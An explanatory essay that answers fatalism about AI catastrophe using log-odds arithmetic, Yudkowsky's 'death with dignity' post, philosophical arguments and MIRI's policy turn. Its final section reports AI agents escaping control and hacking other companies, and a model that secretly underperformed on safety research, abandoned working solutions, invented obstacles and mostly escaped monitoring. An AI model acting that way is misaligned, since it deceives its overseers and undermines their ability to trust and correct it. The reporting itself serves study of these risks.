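# Is it too late to help with AI safety? Fatalism about AI doom and the answers to it

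## The claim that it is too late to help

Fatalism about AI doom is the belief that advanced AI will lead to catastrophe whatever anyone does, so trying to prevent it is pointless. A newcomer to AI safety can quickly come to believe this after reading a few prominent researchers, learning that some of them think human extinction is likely, and wondering what one more person could add.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses humans at almost every mental task. The central fear is that someone will build it before anyone knows how to align it. A person's P(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster.

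Perhaps the best-known pessimist is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a 2022 post about "death with dignity", he put humanity's chances of survival near zero but argued for continuing to work anyway. MIRI, a nonprofit that worked for years on the theory of alignment, had shifted its focus to public communication and policy by its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024). AISafety.info is an interactive FAQ about existential risk from AI, started by Rob Miles (*Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*). Its answer to fatalism is that nobody knows the odds well enough to rule out making a difference.

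### Pessimism without fatalism

Pessimism is the belief that catastrophe is likely, while fatalism is the belief that no available action can change how likely it is. A person can hold either belief without the other. Someone who puts P(doom) at 95% but thinks a treaty would raise the chance of survival from 5% to 15% is a pessimist with an excellent reason to work on the treaty. Someone who puts P(doom) at 2% and thinks nothing can change that is a fatalist but not a pessimist.

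David Krueger, a computer scientist who spent six months helping to establish the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, is a pessimist who still calls for action. He told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course, and he gives this estimate as a reason for them to do so.

The fatalist therefore needs the premise that marginal impact, the difference that one more person or project makes given what others already do, is zero or nearly zero for everything a person could try. People argue for this in three ways.

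One argument is that if survival is nearly impossible, doubling its chance still leaves it nearly impossible, so a person who spends a career raising that chance from 0.1% to 0.2% seems to have achieved nothing. *List of arguments against working on AI safety*, a page on a personal wiki, calls the general attitude the "doomer argument" and summarizes it as "we are so screwed that it's not even worth working on AI safety".

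The same page describes a variant in which one more person makes no difference, because AI will go well without extra help if the optimists are right and nothing will work if the pessimists are. The optimistic view has had serious defenders. *AN #80*, an issue of an alignment newsletter, reported conversations with researchers who expected the machine learning field to try to fix the problem itself as evidence of it came in.

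Another argument is that too little time remains. *What is AI Safety's line of retreat?* supposes that alignment research will not catch up with AI capabilities, because companies are scaling too fast and researchers can solve some of the subproblems only in sequence, however many people join. *Have we already lost?* (2026) reviews several ambitious research agendas and finds that work on them continues but none has been a massive success. A newcomer who needs two years to learn the field may conclude that it will be too late by the time they can contribute.

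We need evidence to judge whether we are doomed or safe by default and how much time is left, but the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

### What one bit is worth

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 50% chance means odds of 1:1, and a 1% chance means odds of 1:99. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, each added unit, called a bit, doubles the odds. If *p* is the probability of survival and *x* its log odds, then

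*x* = log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and *p* = 1 / (1 + 2^(−*x*)).

Plotted against log odds, probability follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. The same change in log odds therefore changes the probability much more in the middle than near either end.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Log odds (bits) | Odds after one more bit | New chance | Gain in percentage points |
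|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1:999 | −9.96 | 2:999 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1:99 | −6.63 | 2:99 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1:1 | 0 | 2:1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 99% | 99:1 | +6.63 | 198:1 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

The same bit is worth about 167 times more at 50% than at 0.1%. The fatalist is right about this, and a person who could choose which world to work in should choose one near 50%. But nobody can choose, so a person has to compare work on AI safety with the other things they could do in the world they are in.

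With eight billion lives at stake, lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives in expectation.

One person does not supply a whole bit, which would double humanity's odds of survival. A single researcher might supply a thousandth of a bit, or a millionth, or might do harm. For contributions this small, the gain in probability is roughly 0.69 × *p*(1 − *p*) × the fraction of a bit, where *p* is the chance of survival. A thousandth of a bit is then worth about 1.4 million expected lives if that chance is 50%, and about 5,500 if it is 0.1%. (The ratio is 250 here, compared with 167 for a full bit, because a full bit raises the 50% chance to a level where each further fraction of a bit adds less probability, and the 0.1% chance to one where it adds more.) A millionth of a bit at 0.1% is worth five or six expected lives. These fractions are only illustrations,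 since nobody has measured anyone's contribution in bits. But the expected gain is zero only if the contribution is zero or the chance of survival is exactly zero. A chance of exactly zero means log odds of minus infinity, which no finite amount of evidence could justify for someone who started with any doubt.

There are reasonable objections to this. Multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes can lead to absurd choices, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Working on some other cause might also save more lives for the same effort. The wiki's author regards this second objection, opportunity cost, as the only argument on the page that is not "totally weak". But anyone who makes it is comparing AI safety with other useful work, and so is no longer claiming that helping is futile.

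### The doomed rock climber

All of this assumes that safety work, at worst, does nothing. But the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?* that if an AI failure is certain, safety measures make matters worse, because they postpone the failure until AI is more powerful.

Their example is a rock climber who is sure to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall. Without it she breaks a few bones, and with it she may die, so a decent bystander keeps the chalk. Cappelen and colleagues build the argument about AI from four premises:

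1. A safety failure is certain to occur, where "failure" means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. The expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safety measures than without them.
4. If you expect an action to make things go worse, you shouldn't do it.

It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. The second and third premises are only about expectations, so there may be pillows as well as spikes at the foot of the cliff, as long as higher falls do more damage on average. The argument does not count against safety in general, because some safety measures, such as sterilizing a scalpel, do not make the thing more powerful. The three philosophers present the argument as a puzzle, since its reasoning seems sound but most people will reject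 its conclusion. They challenge those people to say which premise is false.

Some history supports the third premise. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers. The method began as alignment work and was arguably crucial to making AI reliable enough to sell.

The climber example still gives fatalism little support. The argument works only if actions change outcomes, as the climber's fall depends on whether she gets the chalk. People who accept the argument still have plenty to do. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as policies that might follow.

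They consider three replies. The optimist rejects the first premise and holds that safety can improve until failure is no longer certain. They argue that making disasters rarer isn't enough, because AI will be more powerful by the time the next one happens. Safety would have to improve faster than danger grows, and they see three obstacles to that. The first, "bottlenecking", is that every safeguard depends on fallible people, rules, code and off switches, which can only be made so reliable. The second, the "perfection barrier", is that near-perfect safety takes ever finer control, while doing damage takes no precision. They compare this to darts, where hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. The third, "equilibrium fluctuation", is that if AI itself helps to build the safeguards, its powers to protect and to harm may balance on average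 but still fluctuate, and one bad swing is enough to cause disaster. They also reject the view that a very small chance of avoiding catastrophe justifies the work, because they expect the potential for damage to outgrow the benefit of aiming for perfection. This directly challenges the expected-lives calculation, but they support it with the dartboard comparison and give no figures.

Mitigation means accepting that the climber will fall and putting a net under her. This reply disputes the second premise, since a failure at greater power need not do greater damage if something limits the damage. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation faces the same obstacles in a worse form, just as anyone can make a ripple by throwing a rock into a pond but hardly anyone could undo it. They add that mitigation may spread out the dates at which failure could come, which raises the expected damage when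 damage grows steeply with time. If damage grows with the square of the years elapsed, for example, a failure certain to come in year five does 25 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year one or year nine does 41 on average, although the average date is the same. But they concede that handles bolted to the rock would help the climber up and also give her something to grab as she fell, and they write that climbing with handles "could be a great idea". They acknowledge that real safety techniques often mix prevention with mitigation, so the question stays open for any particular technique.

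The third reply is holism. Holists accept that safety measures make the first failure worse, but they also consider everything that happens afterwards. One holist thinks that the benefits of AI could outweigh even a final disaster, which Cappelen and colleagues regard as a dangerous gamble. Another thinks that a bigger first failure would teach us more. Cappelen and colleagues respond that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every later climb too. But their own case depends on AI developers stopping after a small disaster, just as a low fall protects the climber only if she then stays on the ground. If developers resume, withholding safety has only added a disaster. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a reason to expect them to resume. It argues that an early disaster would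 almost necessarily come from a much dumber AI, and that there is a good chance people would not respond by acting against superintelligence.

The holist closest to the fatalist believes that Armageddon is coming regardless, but that we should at least prevent the smaller horrors on the way. In one example, a terrorist will bomb a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack bigger, but of course we should save it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI which seems safe may attract more funding and bring the end sooner, and that nobody can be completely sure of Armageddon, since a superintelligent AI might ignore us much as we ignore ants. The second reply is consistent with their first premise, which concerns 10,000 deaths rather than extinction, but it rejects the certainty on which the strictest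 fatalism depends.

Suppose that failure is certain without a safety measure, and that the measure gives some chance of avoiding failure but doubles the damage if failure comes. The measure reduces expected harm only if that chance is above one half. If it raises the damage by a tenth, the chance must exceed about 9%. So slight doubt about the first premise is not enough to justify every safety measure, and Cappelen and colleagues are right that the argument is stronger than it looks. The calculation changes if damage has a maximum. If the first failure would kill everyone with or without the measure, the measure cannot make it deadlier, and any chance of avoiding failure is a gain. They accept in a footnote that, if there is a maximum, their argument applies only up to the point where failure might be fatal, but they doubt that AI has such a maximum, since it could also enslave and torture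 people.

The argument also covers only measures that let the climb continue. A commenter on an online posting of Cappelen and colleagues' paper objected that the main safety measure now under discussion is a pause or halt, which amounts to asking the climber to come down.

The most obvious grounds for being certain of failure are published results suggesting that parts of the control problem, such as containing an AI or verifying its behavior, are impossible to solve. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) considers the objection that such results make safety research a wasted effort. He answers that whether the control problem is solvable is still one of the field's most important open questions, and that only more research can help to resolve it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, two of whom helped devise the climber example, are not certain of failure either. Replying to critics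 of a later paper on how humanity might survive AI, they write that none of their own challenges to alignment proves it will fail, and that they mean them only as reasons to assign success a lower probability.

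## Yudkowsky's case for working on at very low odds

Yudkowsky is about as close to certain of failure as anyone who still recommends working on the problem. In an online post dated 1 April 2022, he wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, "or even try very hard". He suggested that, since survival was out of reach, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Much of the post consists of his answers to an imagined reader's questions.

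Yudkowsky's reasons for despair were partly technical. MIRI had failed to solve alignment, and he thought nobody else was close. He dismissed the schemes of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, as too complicated to work in real life. He thought Chris Olah's research on what happens inside neural networks would at best let someone at the AI company DeepMind give a speculative warning that a model might be planning to deceive its makers. He expected the managers to ask what they should do and get no answer, because spotting a plan to deceive doesn't show anyone how to build a system without one. They would then carry on, since the warning was uncertain and rivals were close behind. Even if DeepMind and its competitor Anthropic both stopped, he expected Facebook's AI lab to destroy the world a year or so later.

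### Dignity points

Such low odds make it hard to stay motivated, since doubling the chance of survival moves it, in Yudkowsky's rounded figures, "from 0% to 0%". He therefore proposed measuring progress in bits of log odds, which he called dignity. Bits from different projects add up, so ten bits would raise a 0.1% chance of survival to about 50%. He accepted that enough dignity would in principle mean not dying at all, but he expected only a handful of projects worth a few bits, followed by more bad news.

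On this scale a person can achieve something even if humanity fails. Yudkowsky playfully says that whoever earns humanity one dignity point earns a hundred of their own. Olah is one of his examples, because without Olah it is much less likely that anyone would even try to read a model's intentions from its inner workings. He also counts MIRI's failed research, because nobody could be sure beforehand that the problem would be too hard, so somebody had to make a serious attempt in case that was enough to solve it.

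Some of his examples fit the definition less well. He considers it more dignified if managers receive heroic warnings and go ahead anyway, since that is "a better look on our tombstone". But a warning that the managers were certain to ignore could not have improved the odds, so by the definition it was worth zero bits.

Yudkowsky imagines a reader asking whether dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless battle. He relies on the stricter meaning of the word when he replies, "Don't be ridiculous," and asks how that would increase the log odds of survival. He had fought hardest when survival looked closer to 50% and was now trying a little less hard, but he held that anyone who fights a little longer still adds a little dignity.

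Yudkowsky also saw a practical reason to prepare. He expected to be wrong about many things, and one of his errors might make the problem easier than he thought. People could take advantage of that only if they were already in a good position. In a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021, his example was a group of trustworthy people able to run large machine learning projects without publishing the results. He had only "a few stupid ideas" for the group to try, but he thought people would probably need such a group if good news came.

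### Convenient assumptions

The imagined reader then offers a clever scheme for saving the world and asks whether its inventor should act as if it will work, since "we're all dead anyways" if it can't. Yudkowsky says no. The argument sounds like good expected-value reasoning, since a choice makes no difference in worlds that nobody can save, but his most basic objection is that humanity is unlikely to survive that way. He thought that some unexpected piece of good news was much more likely than the particular one a schemer needs, and that people who kept looking at their real situation would be best placed to use it. He added that, in practice, people who reason like the schemer rarely stop at one assumption.

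Suppose someone assumes that AI progress will slow down, that governments will cooperate, and that their favorite alignment method will work on a superintelligence, and each assumption has a 20% chance of being true. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Even a plan that is certain to succeed in that world adds at most 0.8 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival. A duller project that adds two points in half of all possible futures adds one point overall, so it is the better choice, but someone who has lost count of their assumptions won't notice this.

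The result holds only if the three assumptions are independent. If slower progress made the other two more likely, so that each had a 60% chance given the earlier ones, all three together would have a 7.2% chance, nine times as high. Every plan also depends on assumptions, including a campaign for a treaty. The arithmetic doesn't rule out making assumptions, but it is a reason to keep track of them and their probabilities.

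Yudkowsky also thought that desperate schemes usually do harm, because their inventors have already excused themselves from answering criticism and the schemes draw resources away from work that makes sense in the most likely future.

He gave similar reasons against panic and lying. People who run through the streets wailing lead others to associate belief in AI doom with a lack of emotional control, and that puts everyone in a worse position if hope appears. If good people lie to keep the public calm or to raise money, nobody can rely on what they say. They can no longer coordinate with each other, and after years of false reassurance, the public has no reason to believe them when it suddenly needs to act. Yudkowsky accepted that speaking plainly might drive some people to do unhelpful things, but he thought silence would be worse.

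Yudkowsky wrote of breaking ethical rules that "my ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure". He believed that no extreme, unethical act would save the world, because the people who plan such acts overlook most of the consequences. Someone who wants to rob a bank for the poor, for example, thinks of the money and forgets the damage to trust. Yudkowsky conceded that there might be something to discuss if breaking the rules would actually save the world, so a fanatic who is confident of success can accept his principle and dispute his forecast. The damage to trust is a better reason to keep the rules, since it applies whatever the odds.

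### Two claims without a derivation

Yudkowsky asserts that surprises make things harder more often than easier. He compares alignment to rocketry, where misunderstanding the engineering usually makes a rocket explode sooner and hardly ever lets it fly straight on half the fuel. His claim is plausible wherever many things must go right at once. But he also calls himself a Bayesian who "doesn't update in a predictable direction", meaning that his estimate already includes whatever bad news he expects.

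Both statements can be true. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%, and there is a 90% chance that the next piece of news will halve it to 0.5%. For 1% to be the right estimate now, the other 10% of cases must raise it to 5.5%, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1. Bad surprises are then nine times as likely as good ones, but the good ones are much larger, so nobody has grounds to go below 1% in advance. The claim therefore supports his advice to prepare for good news, but using it to lower an estimate that already accounts for it would be double counting.

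Events since then provide a small test. Yudkowsky predicted in the post that "nobody's going to listen to those people, in the end", meaning the people who understood the danger. In early 2024 MIRI reported one bad surprise and one good one. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and the public and policymakers had been more receptive than expected to arguments about extinction. Two surprises are too few to establish a ratio of good to bad, but the good one was that people were listening, which he had all but ruled out.

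Yudkowsky also asserts that in a complicated and untested field, a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working has a 0% chance in real life. He adds that a plan that seems sure to work, even to him, might have a 50% chance. These figures could fit together if both plans lose the same amount in log odds, which means dividing their odds by the same number. If "sure" means 99%, the fall to 50% divides the odds by 99, and the same division takes 40% down to 0.7%. If it means 90%, the odds are divided by nine, and 40% falls only to about 7%. He offers no record of past plans from which to estimate the right divisor.

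Neither result is zero, and the difference matters at the odds he has in mind. If humanity's chance of survival is 0.1%, a plan that really has a 0.7% chance of saving everyone raises it to about 0.8%. That is worth three dignity points, an outstanding project by his own scoring. His rule is a sensible warning against overconfidence, but people who took it literally would reject some of the work he most wants them to do.

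### What was a joke

The post's date confused readers, as did its title, which announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. In the last exchange, the reader asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers, "Why, of course!" and then advises the reader to decide by figuring out what is true. More than three years later, Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, still described the post as "ostensibly" a joke.

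Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, had settled the question within days, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares endorsed. Bensinger wrote that the only jokes were the title and that last answer. The rest was Yudkowsky's honest view and a way of thinking he found motivating, although he did not mean figures like 0% literally. Bensinger denied that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk, or that it would require its researchers to think in terms of dignity. He added that gloom was not new at MIRI. According to one newspaper, Soares put the chance of adequate safeguards at only 5% in 2014, later became more hopeful for a time, and then turned gloomy again.

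Bensinger also denied that everyone on MIRI's research team put the chance of success below about 5%. He cited a survey he had run a year earlier, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), in which he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Five MIRI researchers answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. One respondent, who answered 20%, pointed out that this might include a future that was far better than the present but could have been better still. A person could therefore answer 70% and think extinction much less likely.

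Bensinger sent the survey to 17 people at MIRI, and five replied. Across all the organizations he approached, 44 of about 117 people replied, and their median answer was 30%. Three of the MIRI researchers answered 70% or below, which is enough to show that the team did not unanimously expect near-certain failure. The survey does not show what the twelve who did not reply thought, and Bensinger warned that the sample might be biased in either direction.

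### From alignment research to a global halt

MIRI has since changed its strategy far more than its view of the technical odds. In early 2024 it announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research, and that its main goal was now an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. It continued some alignment research, but its leaders had less hope than before that anyone would find a technical solution in time. The public's response had given them more hope of a political solution, and they thought the situation "a little less bleak" than a year earlier. They still considered such policy efforts very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan they knew of looked worse to them.

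An enforced global ban would address one of Yudkowsky's reasons for despair in 2022, which was that another company would go ahead if the careful ones stopped. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) says that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert catastrophe. As a first step, it recommends that governments build an "off switch" by tracking the relevant hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agreeing in advance who can order a shutdown and how.

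In the same document, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if no such response comes soon. Because that figure is conditional, it doesn't give their overall estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 5% chance of survival without a halt and an 80% chance with one. If the chance of a halt is 1%, the overall chance of survival is 5.75%. If it is 10%, the overall chance is 12.5%. People who accept MIRI's technical pessimism can still disagree about the overall chance of survival, depending on how likely they think governments are to bring about a halt.

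Yudkowsky and Soares's book, published in September 2025, also makes a conditional claim. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*, they argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone dies. In their view, putting a more responsible group in charge would not help much. On its blog that month, MIRI (2025) considered a single project under tight international controls, with all other development banned, and still thought that by far the most likely result was everyone's death. A journalist who profiled Yudkowsky at the time recalled that, when they first met, Yudkowsky had put the chance of AI killing the journalist at 99.5%.

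Soares was just as pessimistic but rejected fatalism in a podcast interview reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). He thought it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, and he had stopped saving for retirement. But he also said, "I don't think it's inevitable," and that he does everything he can to prevent it. He took hope from an incident in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, because it illustrated part of his argument to the public without, as far as anyone knows, doing lasting harm.

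This mood is rather different from that of 2022, and it continues in the anniversary post of 16 September 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) open by celebrating "still being alive and fighting". They give away 1,000 electronic copies of the book and ask readers to send one to a friend or relative, because "we need all hands on deck". They also give a worrying account of the year, in which AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July, and they complain that OpenAI was slow to admit it.

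MIRI's practical advice has kept much of the 2022 post's code of conduct. Its *Take Action* asks people to start conversations about the risk, to be honest even when time is short, and to avoid unethical or manipulative conduct because it tends to backfire. It warns against treating uncertainty as a reason to do nothing and repeats that hope may come from unexpected places. It still supports Olah's research, though it considers alignment work more important in the long run than now.

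It is less clear how well the new remedy is working. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares called their early conversations with officials in Washington promising, but added that the officials who agreed with them could not solve the problem without many more, in the United States and abroad. In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign to tell the public about the risk of extinction. In *rcc's Shortform*, the forum user rcc (2026) welcomed the effort but doubted that the campaign's video would persuade newcomers, because it does not define superintelligence or explain why superintelligence would kill anyone.

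## The case that uncertainty leaves room to help

A person can answer fatalism without accepting Yudkowsky's odds. *What is this site about?* says that AISafety.info aims to inform people about the risk of extinction rather than advocate a policy, and that it tries to represent every major position where researchers disagree. The site's introduction, *A case for AI safety*, argues that smarter-than-human AI "could lead to human extinction" and reports that experts disagree about whether people will lose control of it. The site's contributors think humanity would lose a fight against a superintelligence with its own goals as surely as a novice would lose to a chess grandmaster. The uncertainty is about what happens before that, including when such a system arrives, whether it is aligned, and whether anyone slows down. The contributors acknowledge that nobody has a widely accepted plan, and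 then direct readers to a section on how to help.

Seehrich's *AISafety.info "How can I help?" FAQ* lists many kinds of work, including machine learning experiments, social science, operations, assessing grants and coaching researchers. A fatalist has to believe that none of this work can make any difference.

The essay *So where's this AI thing going?* says that nobody can predict the result of building superhuman AI, that "the outcome hasn't been decided yet", and that some actions will definitely improve the odds, such as electing leaders who understand the risk and spending more on safety research. But an outcome can be unpredictable even when nobody can change it. If a coin has already landed under a cup, for example, people can't tell which side is up, but it's too late to affect how it fell. The case for helping therefore requires the outcome to be uncertain at least partly because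 it still depends on what people do.

### A small push in two possible worlds

Suppose someone gives 80% credence to a bleak world, where humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival, and 20% to a hopeful one, where it has a 50% chance. Their overall estimate of the chance of survival is then about 10%. They are considering a project that would add a hundredth of a bit to the log odds of survival in either world.

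By the earlier formula for small contributions, a hundredth of a bit adds about 0.0069 × *p*(1 − *p*) to the chance of survival, *p*. That comes to 0.0007 percentage points in the bleak world and 0.173 in the hopeful one. Weighting each gain by its credence gives

0.8 × 0.0007 + 0.2 × 0.173 ≈ 0.035 percentage points.

The project would save about 2.8 million lives in expectation, and about 98% of that comes from the hopeful world. The total is roughly 50 times what someone certain of the bleak world would expect. Even 1% credence in the hopeful world makes the project three and a half times as valuable as it would be with none. So to dismiss the project, a person needs to be very pessimistic and extremely confident in that pessimism.

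Someone with these beliefs should plan mainly for the hopeful world, even though they think it unlikely. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI gave similar advice in a talk, *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*. He distinguished "tightrope" scenarios, where effort can affect the outcome, from "bumper" scenarios, where humanity is fine whatever it does, and "waterfall" scenarios, where it is doomed regardless. He thought people working on these risks should mostly assume they are in a tightrope scenario.

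This resembles the reasoning Yudkowsky warned against, in which an inventor assumes whatever would make a clever scheme work. But Garfinkel's assumption is much broader, since it covers every world where effort helps, while the inventor needs one particular piece of luck. The 80% still counts when a person compares AI safety with another cause. In that comparison, the project is worth 0.035 percentage points, and using 0.173 would overstate its value.

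### Where uncertainty stops helping

The general rule takes a few lines of algebra. Let *m* be the average of *p* across all the worlds a person considers possible, weighted by credence. The value of a small push is proportional to the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which is *m* minus the average of *p*². The variance of *p*, a measure of how much the worlds differ, is the average of *p*² minus *m*². Putting these together,

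average of *p*(1 − *p*) = *m*(1 − *m*) − variance of *p*.

The first term is largest when the overall chance of survival is 50%. The second term is subtracted, and it grows as the possible worlds differ more from one another.

| What the person believes about the chance of survival | Average chance | Gain from 0.01 bit, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| It is 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0007 |
| 80% credence that it is 0.1%, 20% that it is 50% | 10.1% | 0.035 |
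| It is 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.063 |
| It is 50% | 50% | 0.173 |
| Every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely | 50% | 0.116 |
| Half credence in certain doom, half in certain safety | 50% | 0 |

Two people in the table have the same average of 10.1%, but the project is worth less to the one who is unsure which world they live in. Uncertainty helped in the first calculation only because it raised the average from 0.1% to 10.1%. Pointing to uncertainty is therefore a good answer to someone who is confident that the chance is close to zero, but not to the person in the last row, who sees the future as the coin under the cup. Answering that person requires arguing that some of the possible worlds lie between the two extremes.

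Effort can be useful even if, as a determined fatalist might argue, *p* would be 0 or 1 in every world if we knew enough about it. If a candidate is going to lose by 500 votes, a full enough description of the electorate would show that defeat is certain, but 501 more votes would still reverse it. The value of effort depends on how often the margin is small enough for the available effort to close.

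Garfinkel gives a reason to expect that small improvements in safety could matter. He thinks the risk of catastrophe would rise as AI gains dangerous abilities and fall again as people develop safety knowledge, defenses and legal constraints. The aim is to lower the peak and shorten the dangerous period. Imperfect measures, such as moderately reliable tests and unenforced safety standards, help with both. If the risk is 10% a year, for example, humanity has a 35% chance of surviving ten dangerous years and a 43% chance of surviving eight. But partial protection may be worth very little if a single system decides the outcome as soon as someone switches it on. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and more hopeful researchers is about which of these descriptions is right.

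### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) analyze an argument for doom with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if at least one premise is false, and each can be false in two ways. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming so powerful, or people might ban the research. If AI becomes that powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying us, or we might reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

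If each of these routes has a 10% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, humanity's overall chance is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. If each has a 1% chance, the overall chance is about 4%. An overall chance of 0.1% would mean giving each route about a one in 4,000 chance, which takes a lot of confidence about four rather different questions.

A pessimist can fairly reply that the same facts may block several routes to a good outcome at once, since companies and countries too competitive to accept a ban may also be too competitive to supervise their systems properly. Splitting a future into many routes can also easily make it look more likely than it is, because giving each one a few percent seems like a modest concession.

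Three of the four routes need people to work on them. A scientific barrier would save humanity without help, so it raises the average chance of survival but adds nothing to the value of working on safety. A barrier has also become harder to count on. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of tasks AI can complete, mostly in software, is doubling about every 3.6 months.

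Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, relied on versions of the last two in *Success without dignity* (2023), a reply to Yudkowsky. He thought humanity had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. People would first have to prevent misalignment in AI of roughly human ability, then keep AI aligned as it surpassed that level, and also stop anyone else from deploying dangerous systems. Karnofsky expected aligned AI of roughly human ability to change the world so much that almost any outcome would be possible afterwards. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, he had likewise rejected the argument that, because nobody yet knows how to align transformative AI, we are doomed if it comes soon.

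In 2023, developers mostly trained a model to imitate a huge body of human data and then adjusted its behavior with feedback. They now rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices long tasks and is rewarded for results. Developers have some reason to expect humanlike conduct from a model that mainly imitates people. Rewarding results can also reward any cheating that the graders miss, so Karnofsky's first step looks harder now than it did then.

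### What happened in 2026

*Have we already lost?*, a series written in April 2026, asks whether the AI safety community has passed a point after which doom is "both likely and effectively outside of our control". The question combines pessimism with fatalism, and the series answers no.

The author still had many reasons for pessimism. The plan in 2024 had depended on companies promising to halt development if tests revealed dangerous capabilities. Most companies made weaker promises than Anthropic, and Anthropic later loosened its own. Progress was so fast that nobody could rule out almost complete automation of coding by 2028. Anthropic employed most of the field's talent, so an important mistake by its leaders would misdirect much of the field's effort. The US government opposed AI safety efforts and had antagonized allies whose help an international agreement would need.

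On the hopeful side, the author pointed out that hardly anyone building AI wants to die, and that the US public distrusts AI, although mainly because of jobs and electricity. Government safety institutes and most of the companies' safety teams had survived. Dangers that were abstract in 2024 now had concrete examples, which people find easier to take seriously. Even the quarrel between the United States and Europe might help, since European leaders who became convinced of the danger might now be more willing to oppose an American project. The existing alignment methods, which the author called "wing-it style", had kept working at higher levels of ability than some people expected. Models were bad at acting covertly, and nobody had seen one try to sabotage a lab's work.

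That last piece of evidence held up for only a few months. OpenAI's runaway agents had already weakened it by July, and in November OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model had been doing worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff saw the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when presented as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the underperformance. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap, and the gap in Astra grew during reinforcement learning.

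The poor work was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. The poor work is therefore weak evidence of a plan to seize control, but much stronger evidence against leaving safety research to AI, which many people hope will make up for the shortage of time. *How hard a problem is alignment?* predicts that AI will help less with alignment than with most other research, because alignment work calls for caution, and mentions demonstrations of sabotage and deliberate underperformance on this kind of task.

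The political evidence is better. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. These legal duties would replace the voluntary promises that *Have we already lost?* had found disappointing. But Amodei opposes a general pause, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". *Have we already lost?* had complained in April that members of the administration dismissed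 AI safety in those terms.

Public attention has grown too. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September, after a resignation post by an Anthropic researcher led millions to discover that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of extinction. It mentions estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. Axios' companion article, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026), reports that Anthropic researchers put the odds in double digits.

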